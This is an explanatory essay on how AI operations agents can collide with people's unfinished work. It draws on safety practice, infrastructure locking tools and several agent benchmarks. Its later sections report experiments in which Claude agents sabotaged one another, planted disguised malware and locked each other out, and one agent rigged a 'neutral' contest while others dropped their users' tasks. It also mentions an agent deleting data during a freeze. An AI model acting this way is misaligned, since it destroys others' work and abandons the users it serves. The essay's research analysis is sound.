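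The lock shows who applied it, and that person has to remove it. If several people work on a machine, each adds a personal lock, so the machine stays off until the last of them has finished. On Piper Alpha, nobody locked the isolation valves. If the fitter had put his own lock on pump A's energy supply, the operators who decided to skip the overhaul would have had to find him before restoring power, and he knew about the missing valve.

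If the worker has gone home, the employer may remove the lock, but only under a documented procedure. OSHA's *LOTO Tutorial* lists three steps. The employer verifies that the worker is not on the site, makes all reasonable efforts to reach them, and makes sure they know the lock is gone before they resume work. When somebody's life depends on the lock, this procedure is better than a fixed expiry time, because an eight-hour lease would release the machine during a nine-hour repair.

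Some equipment can't hold a lock, so workers attach a *tag* instead, with a warning such as "Do Not Start". OSHA requires employers to teach the limits of tags, including that they provide no physical restraint and "may evoke a false sense of security". If the equipment can hold a lock, an employer may use a tag instead of a lock only if it can show that the tag, together with additional measures, protects workers as well as a lock would.

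Most announcements in IT work like warning tags on machinery. A ticket, a chat message or a note in a configuration file tells others to leave a server alone but doesn't stop them from touching it. OSHA doesn't accept push buttons and selector switches as ways to cut off a machine's energy, because they only act on the control circuit. Pausing the program that normally restarts a database has a similar weakness, because an agent can still start the database another way.

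Software locks are often easier to remove than a padlock. OSHA requires a lock that nobody can take off without excessive force or unusual techniques, such as bolt cutters. An agent with administrator rights may be able to override a software lock by adding one option to a command.

### Change calendars, maintenance windows and freezes

A *change calendar* is a shared schedule of planned changes and of periods when changes are not allowed. An entry typically contains a short description, the affected service, the planned start and end, the person responsible, a risk rating and a plan for reversing the change. The calendar is mainly meant to help people notice in advance when two teams have planned conflicting work for the same evening.

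For an agent that wants to know whether work is in progress now, three things are usually missing:

- **The real start and end.** Suppose an engineer plans a rebuild for 14:00 to 15:00, starts at 14:30 and finishes at 15:10. The calendar is wrong for the first half hour, when nothing is happening, and for the last ten minutes, when an agent would see no current entry and might interrupt the rebuild. Many ticket systems have fields for the actual times, but people often fill them in afterwards.
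- **The exact resources.** An entry for "orders database maintenance" doesn't tell an agent whether replica 2 is involved. It may also leave out the configuration program, the load balancer and the backup job that the engineer has to touch on the way.
- **The conditions for stopping.** An engineer may plan to reverse the change if errors exceed 1%. If the agent doesn't know this, it may start its own repair at 1.2%, just as the engineer begins to reverse the change.

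A *maintenance window* is a period set aside for disruptive work. An open window doesn't mean that work is under way, and most windows probably include long stretches when none is. Work can also continue after the window ends. Amazon's managed database service, for instance, starts maintenance within a weekly 30-minute window, but larger jobs may run longer.

A *change freeze* bars all but emergency changes for a time, for example over a shop's busiest weekend. It prevents many possible collisions by stopping new operations from starting. It doesn't finish operations already under way, so an engineer may leave a half-completed migration in place until the freeze ends. A freeze works only if people and programs obey it or software enforces it, as the deletion by Replit's agent showed.

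### What a calendar does to a program that doesn't ask

AWS Systems Manager, an administration service, includes a tool called Change Calendar for creating calendars that programs can query. An administrator makes each calendar either open by default, with events that close it, or closed by default, with events that open it. A program sends the names of one or more calendars, and optionally a time, and receives the answer "open" or "closed". If it names several calendars, the answer is "open" only if all of them are open. If it asks about the present, the answer can also include the time of the next change.

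With that last item, an agent checking the calendar at 13:58 can tell that a ten-minute repair would run into the closed period starting at 14:00. It couldn't tell this if it knew only that the calendar was open.

Some AWS tools can check the calendar. An administrator can set recurring configuration tasks to run only while the calendar is open, or add a check that stops an automated procedure if the calendar is closed. But a closed calendar doesn't by itself restrict the rest of AWS. If an agent sends a reboot command directly to the server service, the service reboots the machine without checking the calendar. GitLab's deployment software works similarly. It sets a variable during a freeze, and a deployment job stops only if its author wrote a rule that checks the variable.

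The calendar also doesn't identify who closed it. If an engineer closes it for her rebuild and then runs an automated procedure that checks the same calendar, her own procedure stops too, because the calendar returns the same result to every caller. A lock lets software distinguish the holder from everyone else. The result also applies to the whole calendar, so an administrator who wants a separate result for replica 2 has to keep a separate calendar for it.

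### Terraform's state lock

Terraform, the program that DataTalks.Club used to manage its cloud resources, locks its state file before any command that could change it, if the file's storage supports locking. Anyone who starts another run on the same file gets an error that shows who holds the lock, the kind of operation and when it began. The lock therefore also works as an announcement, and its start time is accurate because Terraform records it when the run begins.

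Terraform's state lock blocks only other Terraform runs on the same state file. An engineer can still change the same server in AWS's web console, and so can a script or an agent that calls AWS directly. A Terraform run that uses a different state file isn't blocked either, even if both files list the same server. A user can also switch locking off for a single command.

Terraform's lock on its state file lasts for one command, which can be much shorter than the whole operation. If a migration takes three Terraform runs with manual checks in between, the file is unlocked during those checks, and an agent can start its own run. Engineers who want to protect the whole operation need something that lasts longer than a single command, such as a hold in the system that launches all Terraform runs.

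If Terraform crashes, the lock may stay in place because it has no expiry time. Terraform's command for removing it requires the lock's identifier. Before removing the lock, an agent would need to know that the holder is gone. OSHA's procedure for an absent worker fits well here. The agent should try to reach the person named in the lock and tell them if it removes the lock.

Terraform also has a form of version check. A user can save a plan of intended changes, have someone review it and apply it later. If another run has changed the state file since the plan was saved, Terraform rejects the plan as stale. This catches changes that Terraform recorded, but a manual change in the web console doesn't alter the state file, so the plan can still pass.

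### Field ownership and disruption budgets in Kubernetes

Kubernetes protects parts of an object from accidental changes. When a program *applies* a configuration, it specifies values for certain fields, and Kubernetes records the program as the manager of those fields. If another program applies a different value for one of them, Kubernetes rejects the request and names the current manager. The second program can remove the field from its configuration, adopt the existing value and share management of the field, or force its own value.

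A *disruption budget* protects running copies of an application. An administrator specifies, for example, that at least two of three copies must stay available. Programs that empty a machine for maintenance normally request that Kubernetes *evict* each copy, and Kubernetes rejects the request if too few would remain. This prevents the write skew in the earlier example with three replicas. Both requests go to Kubernetes, which updates the count as it grants the first eviction and therefore rejects the second.

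The two safeguards apply to different requests, and each has an ordinary route around it:

| Request | Field ownership | Disruption budget |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a new value to a field that another program manages | Rejects it | Doesn't apply |
| Apply the same value with the force option | Lets it through and changes the manager | Doesn't apply |
| Edit the field directly instead of applying a configuration | Lets it through and changes the manager | Doesn't apply |
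| Evict a copy when the budget is used up | Doesn't apply | Rejects it |
| Delete a copy directly | Doesn't apply | Lets it through |
| Delete the whole application | Doesn't apply | Lets it through |

Kubernetes' documentation strongly recommends that controllers always use the force option for objects they own and manage, because a controller may have no way to resolve a conflict. That makes sense for a program with one narrow task, like a thermostat. But an agent that is unsure who else is working on an object loses valuable information if it forces the change instead of heeding the rejected request.

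Disruption budgets also don't limit the rollout of a new version, which follows separate settings. They can't prevent a hardware failure, although Kubernetes counts the lost copy against the budget. When Kubernetes refuses an agent's request, the cause may therefore be a failure, someone's maintenance or both.

The ownership record can help an agent notice work in progress. It includes when each manager last made a change, and the manager's name often identifies the tool. If a deployment program normally sets the number of copies, but an interactive editing command set it to zero twelve minutes ago, a person has probably intervened. But the record usually doesn't include that person's name or reason, and it remains after the work has ended.

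### Statesman and the combined effect of changes

Two changes that are each safe alone can cause harm together, even if they affect different objects. *A Network-State Management Service* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2014) describes Statesman, which Microsoft built so that independent programs could manage the same network. The programs propose changes instead of making them directly, and a component called the checker decides which ones to carry out.

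Statesman keeps three versions of the network's state. The *observed state* is what its monitor last measured, such as whether a link is up or which firmware a switch runs. Each program writes a *proposed state*, which contains only the values to be changed. The checker combines acceptable proposals into a *target state*, and an updater then changes the network to match.

The checker works in several steps:

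1. It compares each proposal with the latest observed state and discards those that no longer make sense, because the change has already happened or a failure has made it impossible.
2. It looks for conflicts between the remaining proposals.
3. It resolves them by a rule that the operators choose. Either the last writer wins, or a program with a higher-priority lock on the equipment does.
4. It merges the surviving proposals and tests the result against *invariants*, conditions that must always hold.

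Two programs can conflict even when they change different values, so comparing the names of those values isn't enough to find every conflict. For example, a traffic program might write new routes through switch B while an upgrade program writes a new firmware version for it. The switch can't be relied on to forward traffic while it installs firmware. To detect such conflicts, Statesman has a model of which values depend on which others. Routing depends on the switch's configuration, which depends on its firmware, which depends on its power. With a priority lock, the upgrade program could hold the switch until the upgrade finished, and the checker would reject new routes through the switch in the meantime.

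The invariants catch conflicts between changes to different switches. For example, two switches may connect a group of servers to the rest of the network. The upgrade program proposes taking down one, and a repair program proposes taking down the other because of a faulty link. Either change alone would leave the servers connected. The checker tests them together, finds that the servers would lose their connection, and can accept at most one.

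Statesman also records intent better than an ordinary declared configuration. In the replica example, a declaration of three replicas doesn't show that an engineer stopped one on purpose. In Statesman, the engineer's program would have to propose the temporary state too, so the target state would include the stopped replica. An agent could see that the observed and target states agree and that nothing needs repair. The agent still wouldn't know what the program will do next, because Statesman doesn't record later steps until the program proposes them.

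Programs can choose between up-to-date readings and cached ones, which are at most five minutes old and take fewer resources to serve. A program that uses cached readings may propose changes that no longer fit, but the checker tests them against the latest observed state, much as in optimistic concurrency control.

When the team presented Statesman, it had run for ten months in ten of Microsoft's Azure data centers, with about 20,000 devices and three management programs. This is good evidence that the design works in practice on a large network, though it doesn't show how many outages Statesman prevented.

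Statesman's protection depends on changes going through it. If an engineer logs in to a switch and shuts down a link by hand, the observed state changes but the target state doesn't. The updater would presumably try to bring the link back up, much as Puppet restarted Reddit's autoscaler. Statesman's last-writer-wins rule can also lose updates, so it suits values that a program can safely propose again.

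### A 2026 proposal for network agents

In *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management*, Janz, Camacho and colleagues (2026) apply similar ideas to AI agents that manage networks. This is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Four individuals wrote it, and it is not an IETF standard.

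The draft distinguishes five kinds of conflict. Statesman's design covers some of them much better than others:

| Kind of conflict | Example | Would Statesman's checker catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard contradiction | One request limits a mobile cell to less than 5 Mbps, another demands more than 8 | Yes, if both requests become proposals about the same value |
| Soft contradiction | One goal requires more bandwidth, another limits the cost | Only if someone states the cost limit as an invariant |
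| Ordering conflict | Two agents change one device, and the result depends on who goes first | Yes, because it handles both proposals |
| Impact conflict | An antenna adjustment improves coverage, and a power-saving feature cancels the gain | Only if the dependency model or an invariant includes this effect |
| Conflict with a standing rule | An agent's change contradicts a manual setting or built-in policy | Only if the rule is an invariant or part of the state that Statesman knows |

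Janz and colleagues give even more weight to whether inspecting the plans can reveal a conflict. Many conflicts appear only once the changes interact. In their main example, an operator increases the capacity of a *slice*, a part of a mobile network reserved for one use. The radio software takes capacity from a neighboring slice within a fraction of a second. The routing software needs seconds to minutes to adjust, while admission control is already accepting more users for the larger slice. Until the routes catch up, the neighboring slice misses its latency target, even though every program has worked correctly.

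A check on the final state alone would miss this failure, because it happens while the operation is in progress and both slices may have enough capacity once all the programs have finished. Statesman could catch it only if it received the intermediate states as proposals and had an invariant for the neighboring slice's latency.

The draft recommends several layers of protection. Fixed rules first exclude forbidden actions. A decision method suited to the conflict then chooses among the rest, for example by priority or by weighing the goals. A *digital twin*, a simulated copy of the network, tests the chosen combination before anyone applies it. If something still goes wrong, the system returns to the last configuration known to work and alerts an operator.

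The simulation addresses a gap in Statesman, since nobody can list every harmful interaction as an invariant. But its input must also include the unfinished operations, or it will simulate a network without them. The fallback has a similar problem, because returning to the last good configuration may undo half the work of an engineer who is halfway through a migration.

Janz and colleagues leave inconsistent views of the network to a separate layer that synchronizes state. That division is reasonable for a standards document, but it leaves out stale reads. The draft is more helpful on who should decide. It criticizes an IETF proposal for network agents that defines how agents communicate but barely mentions conflicts between them. It recommends putting each agent inside an existing *management domain*, which holds the authoritative state and can already resolve conflicts, instead of letting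 the agent and the domain change the same equipment as equals. Statesman also gives one component the final say. The draft reports no experiments, so its recommendations rest on argument and earlier standards work, while Statesman has the stronger practical record.

### Do these practices reduce failures?

The best-known figures on change control in IT come from DORA, a research program that surveys people who build and run software. In the book *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim report DORA's finding that teams that needed approval from someone outside the team, such as a manager or a change advisory board, took longer to deliver changes, released less often and took longer to recover from failures. External approval had no correlation with the share of changes that failed. DORA's 2019 report found that respondents with heavyweight approval processes were 2.6 times as likely to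 be low performers, and again found no evidence that formal external approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

*Accelerate* concludes that external approval is worse than no approval process at all, but its correlations don't establish that. A company may introduce an approval board because its systems are old and fragile, or because a bad outage frightened its managers. It would then have both a board and slow, risky releases, even if the board helped slightly. Banks and hospitals may also have stricter rules and more complicated systems than a young software company. The surveys rely on respondents' own estimates, and someone who resents the approval process may judge the company's performance more harshly.

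Still, the lack of correlation between approval boards and failures counts against the claim that boards prevent many failures. A large effect would probably have shown up, unless companies with boards also made much riskier changes. The result on speed is more plausibly causal, because waiting for a weekly meeting takes time.

The survey results don't measure collisions, and approving a change is different from announcing it. A board can approve two good changes for the same hour, and a team can announce its work without asking permission. The results are therefore a reason to doubt that adding another approver would keep an agent from interrupting a rebuild, but they don't show that the agent should ignore the calendar.

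A fair test would randomly assign some teams' changes to a shared calendar or a software check and compare how often the changes interrupt each other. The other evidence is mostly about single systems. Piper Alpha shows that a procedure is of little use if people don't follow it. Statesman shows that software can check every proposal it receives, even during a busy shift.

### Are calendars too unreliable for software?

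An engineer could object that an agent should not rely on a calendar of planned work at all, because entries cover whole services, people forget to update them, and urgent repairs often never appear. An agent that obeyed every entry would spend hours waiting for work that had finished or never started. If it also assumed that an empty calendar meant no work was in progress, it would sometimes interfere with a repair.

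Even an imperfect calendar can help an agent estimate whether someone is working on a service. In an invented example, people work on a service for 50 of 1,000 hours, and the calendar has entries for 100 hours, including 40 of those 50. When there is an entry, the chance that someone is working is 40%. When there is none, it is 10 in 900, or about 1.1%. Without the calendar, the agent's estimate would be 5% for any hour.

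The agent usually arrives because of an alarm, however, and maintenance causes alarms. Suppose an alarm is ten times as likely during an hour with work as during an hour without. The chance that work is in progress when an alarm fires is then

$$\frac{50 \times 10}{50 \times 10 + 950} \approx 34\%$$

without a calendar, and

$$\frac{10 \times 10}{10 \times 10 + 890} \approx 10\%$$

if the agent has checked and found no entry. The calendar has removed more than two thirds of the risk, but one in ten is still far too high for restarting a database that someone may be rebuilding.

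The objection is therefore right that an empty calendar isn't permission to act, but it is a much weaker argument against treating an entry as a reason to ask. If the agent finds an entry, it can contact the person named there before acting, and a wrong entry then means an unnecessary message and a short wait. Whether the wait is acceptable depends on the alarm. Ten minutes matters little if one of three replicas is down, but a great deal if customers can't pay.

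A calendar entry can also lead an agent to ignore a real fault. Suppose the calendar lists database maintenance, and replica 3 crashes for an unrelated reason. The agent may attribute the alarm to the maintenance and take no action. The operators on Piper Alpha made a related mistake when they assumed that the one job they knew about was the only one affecting pump A. An agent should check whether the listed work involves the server and would explain the symptom, and ask if it can't tell.

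Organisations can make the records more accurate by having scripts create them automatically as the work runs. For example, the script that starts a rebuild could open an entry for replica 2, extend it while the copy is running, and close it when the replica is back in service. The entry would then show the actual start and end times and the exact resource, and nobody would have to remember to write it. Work done by hand would still be missing, and a script that crashed could leave an entry that expires while the replica is half rebuilt. Marking such an entry "owner unreachable" would be safer than deleting it, because the replica may not be ready when the script stops.

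## Experiments on agents whose surroundings change while they work

In an experiment, researchers can change a system at a chosen moment and know exactly what the agent had read before the change. Companies can rarely reconstruct this after an incident. Most experiments so far test whether an agent notices that something has changed, and far fewer test whether it recognizes that somebody else is still working.

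### Changes between looking and acting

Security researchers describe the conflict window as the gap between *time of check* and *time of use* (TOCTOU). An attacker who changes a system during this gap can make a program act on something it never checked, and a colleague can cause the same error by accident.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, estimated how many everyday agent tasks contain such a gap. They started with 97 tasks from an existing test set with simulated banking, travel, office and chat programs, and removed those that were about attacks or needed only one tool call. They named the remaining 66 tasks TOCTOU-Bench. They then checked each task's correct sequence of calls for an early call that reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call that relies on it being unchanged. They found this pattern in 56 of the 66.

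Agents could have failed this way in these 56 tasks, but nobody changed the calendar while an agent was working. The figure therefore measures how common it is for an agent to check something and act on it later, not how often this goes wrong.

Lilienthal and Hong then tried three defences on an agent that used GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

- **Rewriting the request.** A model rephrased the user's request to discourage plans with a gap. The number of plans with the pattern fell only from 55 to 53.
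- **Monitoring the calls.** A program compared the agent's tool calls with a list of risky pairs. It caught 25% of the exposed sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% of those in the agent's plans. GPT-4o had drawn up the list from the tools' descriptions alone, without seeing the requests.
- **Combining tools.** A single tool did the check and the action together. In the chat program, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

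The combined tool had by far the largest effect, and it leaves very little time between the check and the action for anyone else to make a change. It shortens that gap by removing the model's inference between the two steps, so the agent can't think about what the check returned. For example, a tool that checks whether a replica is stopped and, if so, starts it would interrupt the engineer's rebuild within a tenth of a second.

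With all three defences, the share of runs that contained the pattern fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs to five. The 12% is puzzling because 55 of the 66 plans (83%) had contained the pattern. It may include only the runs where the monitor detected the pattern, since 14% of 55 is about eight. In that case, many more runs were exposed, both with and without the defences.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source agents that operate a web browser, using nine pages built for the purpose and five real websites. While the agent planned its next step, an advertisement or pop-up moved to where it was about to click, a value such as a price changed, or a time limit ran out. In one case, the user asked for a ticket if it cost at most $600. The agent saw a price of $500, but the price had risen to $700 by the time it bought the ticket.

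All ten agents failed every case with a changed value or an expired time limit, and seven failed all 14 cases. The other three passed the five cases with a changed layout, because they select a button by its identity in the page's code rather than its position on the screen. If an advertisement covers the button, such an agent either still presses the right button or gets an error. Selecting by identity didn't help with the ticket, because the button for buying it was still the same. A restart command has the same weakness, because the name it uses for the replica stays correct while someone is rebuilding that replica.

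The researchers tested two defences on one of the agents. They ran each case ten times and counted it as a failure if any run went wrong. Adding a warning about page changes to the agent's instructions had no measurable effect, and all 14 cases still failed. None failed when a program recorded changes to the page while the agent planned and checked the record just before each action. The program added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the check and the action, compared with roughly ten seconds of planning.

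The drop from 100% to zero measures wrong actions prevented, not tasks completed. When the program detects a change, it cancels the action and alerts the user. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that on a page with rotating advertisements, an agent could spend much of its time stopped. The program also detects only changes since the agent last looked, so it can miss an operation that began earlier, such as the replica rebuild.

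### A reminder compared with the new value

The warning may have failed because it told the agents that pages change without telling them what had changed. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference. An agent had to book a clinic session that fitted a user's calendar. After the agent had seen the session's location, the location changed in the clinic's records. Before the agent confirmed the booking, the page showed either nothing extra, a reminder to check and a link to the record, or the same reminder with the current location.

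Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, succeeded in none of 16 bookings with nothing extra, in two of 16 with the reminder, and in 15 of 16 with the current location. The record was available throughout, and in the reminder condition it was one click away. The model could use the new information when it was supplied but almost never fetched it, even with a reminder on the page.

It did much better on another task. The agent had to approve an insurance claim, and the policy's limit changed after it had read the policy. The correct amount was

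$$\min(\text{claimed} - \text{deductible},\ \text{current limit}).$$

With a claim of $900, a deductible of $100 and a limit of $1,000, the agent should approve $800, or $700 if the limit has since dropped to $700. Opus 5 went back to the policy without prompting and got all ten claims right. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 got one of ten right on its own and nine of ten when the approval page showed the current policy. The Sonnet result is weaker evidence because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for all the tests in the paper.

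Opus 5 may have reread the policy because it needed an exact number for its calculation, while it may have considered the location settled. The experiment doesn't confirm this explanation, but it does show that one model can catch every change in one task and miss every change in another. A single rate for how often agents notice changes would therefore mean little.

Kadu and colleagues also checked their test more carefully than is usual. Before running any agent, they verified that the change took effect only after the program had shown the old value, and that the task could still be solved. They then tested whether the grading software would accept corrupted records. It rejected all 26 in one set but only 25 of 39 in a set made by outsiders. An agent can therefore fail this kind of test because the test is flawed, for example if the change came too early or the agent never received the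 page.

### Gaia2 and the time a model spends thinking

Most tests pause simulated time while the model works out its next step. In *Gaia2*, a benchmark by researchers at Meta (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), time keeps passing, so messages from other people and other events arrive while the model is still generating its answer. The benchmark has 1,120 scenarios on a simulated phone with messages, email, a calendar and nine other apps. A grading program compares every action that changes something with a list of the correct actions, including their order and timing.

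OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had the best overall score, 42.1%, but scored 0.0% on tasks with time limits. In one of these, the agent asks colleagues who will order a taxi, and has to order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. When the researchers removed the delay caused by the model's thinking, its score on these tasks rose to 34.4%. GPT-5 could therefore work out the right actions in about a third of these tasks but always took too long. With the same change, Claude 4 Sonnet improved from 8.1% to 26.7%.

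With reasoning set to minimal, GPT-5 completed 5.2% of the timed tasks, but its overall score was only 18.2%, so less reasoning did not solve the problem. Longer reasoning about a fault may likewise improve an operations agent's decision, but the readings it relies on get older in the meantime. Froger and colleagues suggest that agents should act quickly on routine steps and save long reasoning for hard ones.

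Another group of tasks tests whether an agent adapts to a change, such as a friend replying to suggest a different meeting time. Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking scored highest on these, at 42.1%. The tasks are easier in one respect than working on a server, because the software adds notifications about important events to the agent's context before each step. An agent on a server gets no such notification when an engineer logs in and stops a database.

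Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* still listed GPT-5 first in June 2026, with the same 42.1%. Its newest entries were from 30 September 2025, and Meta had submitted all of them. The scores are more than a year old, so they don't measure how well the models of late 2026 handle events that arrive during reasoning.

### One incident at a time, or many at once

Benchmarks for operations agents put an agent in charge of a running service and introduce a fault. *SREGym* (2026) contains 90 such problems in site reliability engineering (SRE), the job of keeping online services working. The problems run on a live system, with background disturbances added for realism. Each test in these benchmarks typically starts with a clean system and an explicit task to resolve one incident, and ends when the agent submits its answer.

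According to Tian and colleagues, the best results on *SREGym* are 72.6% of incidents diagnosed and 78.5% mitigated. Agents can score higher on mitigation than on diagnosis because some remedies, such as returning to the previous version of a program, can work even if the agent has misunderstood the cause. End-to-end results differ by up to 40% between agents.

In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian and colleagues start the agent every two minutes with a list of all alerts so far, rather than an incident to solve. The agent then has 110 seconds to investigate and act. Over an hour, the benchmark introduces about 60 faults, with around six active at a time on average and at most 11. Some are defective code or configuration changes, which go live through the normal release process while the agent is working. The benchmark removes each fault after four to twelve minutes, whether or not the agent has repaired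 it.

An agent can earn credit for three things on each fault. Let $a_f$ be 1 if it correctly linked an alert from fault $f$ to an incident, $b_f$ be 1 if it named the right service and the exact part at fault, and $c_f$ be 1 if its repair worked while the fault was still active. Each is 0 otherwise. With $N$ faults, the score is

$$\frac{100}{3N}\left(1 - \frac{d}{2}\right)\sum_{f} a_f\bigl(1 + b_f(1 + c_f)\bigr),$$

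where $d$ is 1 if the agent tried something forbidden, such as deleting the whole test environment, and 0 if it didn't. A correct diagnosis counts only if the agent also linked the alert, and a repair counts only if both came before it. An agent that diagnosed every fault and repaired none would score 66.7.

The best of ten methods, which used fixed rules to group the alerts and called a language model once per round, scored 41.3. A simple script without a language model came second with 33.5. The best method linked 77.5% of the faults to an incident and located 49.1%, but repaired only 1.7%. No method repaired more than 2.4%.

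It would be wrong to conclude from 78.5% and 41.3 that overlapping faults cut an agent's performance by about half. The two benchmarks differ in almost everything else as well:

| | *SREGym* | *SRE-Marathon* |
|---|---|---|
| Active faults | Typically one | About six, at most 11 |
| What the agent receives | A task to resolve an incident | All alerts so far, every two minutes |
| Time for a repair | Until the agent submits its answer | Four to twelve minutes |
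| What the number measures | Share of incidents diagnosed or mitigated | Average partial credit per fault |
| Models behind the quoted scores | Frontier models | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, chosen for their low cost |

The two repair rates, 78.5% and 2.4%, are the closest comparison, and the gap between them is much wider. But the weaker models and the short time limit could explain much of it.

Tian and colleagues also ran one of their agents with fewer faults. It repaired 50% of the faults when there were five, 18.3% when there were ten and 0.6% when there were about 60. Overlap between faults probably contributed to this decline, because when several faults affect the same services, it is hard to tell which one set off an alert. Depending on the application, 39% to 76% of alerts fitted more than one active fault. However, the faults in the smaller runs also stayed in place until the end,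 so the agent had much more time for each. Tian and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a controlled measurement of concurrency.

Many of the failures would probably have happened even with a single fault and no changes by anyone else. One agent directed 44 of its 46 actions at faulty services but repaired none of the faults. In another run, Claude Code found the right service, then tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. It reached the correct remedy, a return to the previous version, only two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault.

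The failures most likely to come from concurrent change are actions on services that had no active fault. These made up 46% of the 69 actions by the highest-scoring method. The agent may have taken some of them on outdated information, just after the benchmark removed a fault. Others may have been misdiagnoses. The published count doesn't separate the two.

A more serious limitation for work in progress is that every code or configuration change the benchmark releases contains a defect, so an agent can earn credit by reversing recent changes but never by leaving one alone. An agent trained on such a benchmark might learn to reverse an engineer's half-finished migration. Some of the tested agents did harm even with no colleague's work to disrupt. Four methods using Kimi K2.5 left 24% to 50% more requests failing or slow than when no agent was used.

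### Three copies of a model and one backend

Anthropic studied what agents do when other agents keep undoing their work. In an experiment published in August 2026, it started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. All three had to migrate the same backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) from Python, each to a different programming language. Nobody told the agents about one another. Each run lasted four hours, and there were 120 runs per model.

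An agent that replaced the backend with its own version would later find that version replaced by another. All the models Anthropic tested quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage the other agents while protecting their own work. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out and planted malicious software, some of it disguised as another agent's.

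Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all agents but one gave up and refused to take part any longer.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a resolution, for example to stop.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going on after four hours.

Ninety-eight percent of runs with Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time, ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

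The 98% measures only how runs ended, and it includes some in which one Mythos 5 agent won by force, then restored the others' access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic notes that the Mythos models often locked others out before resolving the conflict, and that more capable models can take forceful action sooner. If the backend had been serving customers, they might have had an outage even in a run counted as a success.

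Many truces began when an agent concluded that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Agents then left explanations and apologies where the others would read them, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to intervene. An agent running Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not.

The best available outcome was for the agents to ask a person, because only the people who gave the instructions could decide which language they wanted. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead settled the question peacefully among themselves, with a contest to see which language gave the fastest application. The agent assigned to Rust looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favor Rust. That agent won, and the losing agents gave up the tasks their users had set them.

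### Were hidden colleagues or incompatible goals to blame?

The experiment can't establish that the agents fought because nobody had told them about each other, since their goals were incompatible as well as hidden. One backend can't be entirely in three languages, so at least two of the three agents would have failed even if all of them had known everything from the start.

Anthropic reports no condition that separates the two explanations. Separating them would take at least two more sets of runs. In one, the agents would have the same conflicting tasks but learn about each other at the start. If they then asked a person before doing any damage, the secrecy was an important cause. In the other, nobody would tell the agents about each other, but their tasks would be compatible, such as migrating different parts of the backend to the same language. If they still sabotaged one another whenever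 something changed unexpectedly, incompatible goals would not be necessary for sabotage.

There is some evidence that agents interfere with each other even when their tasks don't conflict. Mythos 5 agents killed each other's processes in a shared directory, although they had only math problems to solve and didn't need to stop one another to do so. But the agents shared a limit on outside requests, which may have given them a reason to compete, and a single incident can't replace the missing test runs of agents whose tasks don't conflict.

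The truces suggest that it matters whether agents understand why others are changing things. This evidence is also indirect, because newer models were more likely to reach a truce and may differ from older ones in many ways, such as being more reluctant to do harm whatever they believe about the other agents.

In the replica example, the agent and the engineer share the goal of a working replica, and a message that the rebuild would finish at 14:40 would probably have prevented the damage. In the migration experiment, each agent would have learned from such a message that it had a rival. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can mistake other people's work for obstruction and respond aggressively, but it gives little indication of how often they do so when everyone's goals are compatible.

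### Similar agents that make the same choice

Agents can also interfere with each other because they are too similar. In another Anthropic experiment, agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon started programs that checked up to 30 times a second whether there was room for their jobs. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

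Asking more often is sensible for one agent but useless if they all do it. Anthropic's explanation is that copies of a model with similar instructions tend to make the same decision. In an early version of another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their code branch the same name. The queue result comes from a single run, which Anthropic may have picked because it was so extreme, and it involves an overloaded resource rather than somebody's unfinished work. Operations agents could still cause the same trouble if, for example, 20 copies received the same alarm and all restarted the same service.

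A more controlled test in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) supports this explanation. Groups of nine agents had to spread out their requests to complete up to eight jobs. Groups running the model Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average, 7.25 when each agent's prompt also included a different number, and 5.12 when all nine prompts included the same number. The improvement therefore came from the differences between agents. Google's Gemini also did best with different numbers, but agents running Haiku, a smaller Claude model, all made the same choice whatever numbers they received.

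Newer models also have fewer conflicts when they write code together, partly because their agents tend to work on separate files. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build a computer game in one shared repository. In the groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but merged only a small share. Many conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but each worked mainly on its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high merge rate with a lot of work on shared files. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

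Working on separate files is a good way to avoid conflicts, but agents on live infrastructure often can't do the equivalent. When a shared database fails, for example, the agent has to work on the same database as the engineer.

### When every user has a separate agent

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) comes closer to separating missing information from competing goals. It compares three arrangements in which several users' requests draw on the same limited resource. In the first, a single agent serves all the users. In the second, each user has a separate agent, and the agents can message each other. The third is the same as the second but without messages. Since the users' requests stay the same, any difference between the last two comes from communication.

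In one of the four settings, researchers' agents shared an overnight budget for running jobs, and the budget was too small for all of them. The figures show the value of the completed jobs as a share of the best possible result:

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents with messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents without messages | 7% | 2% |

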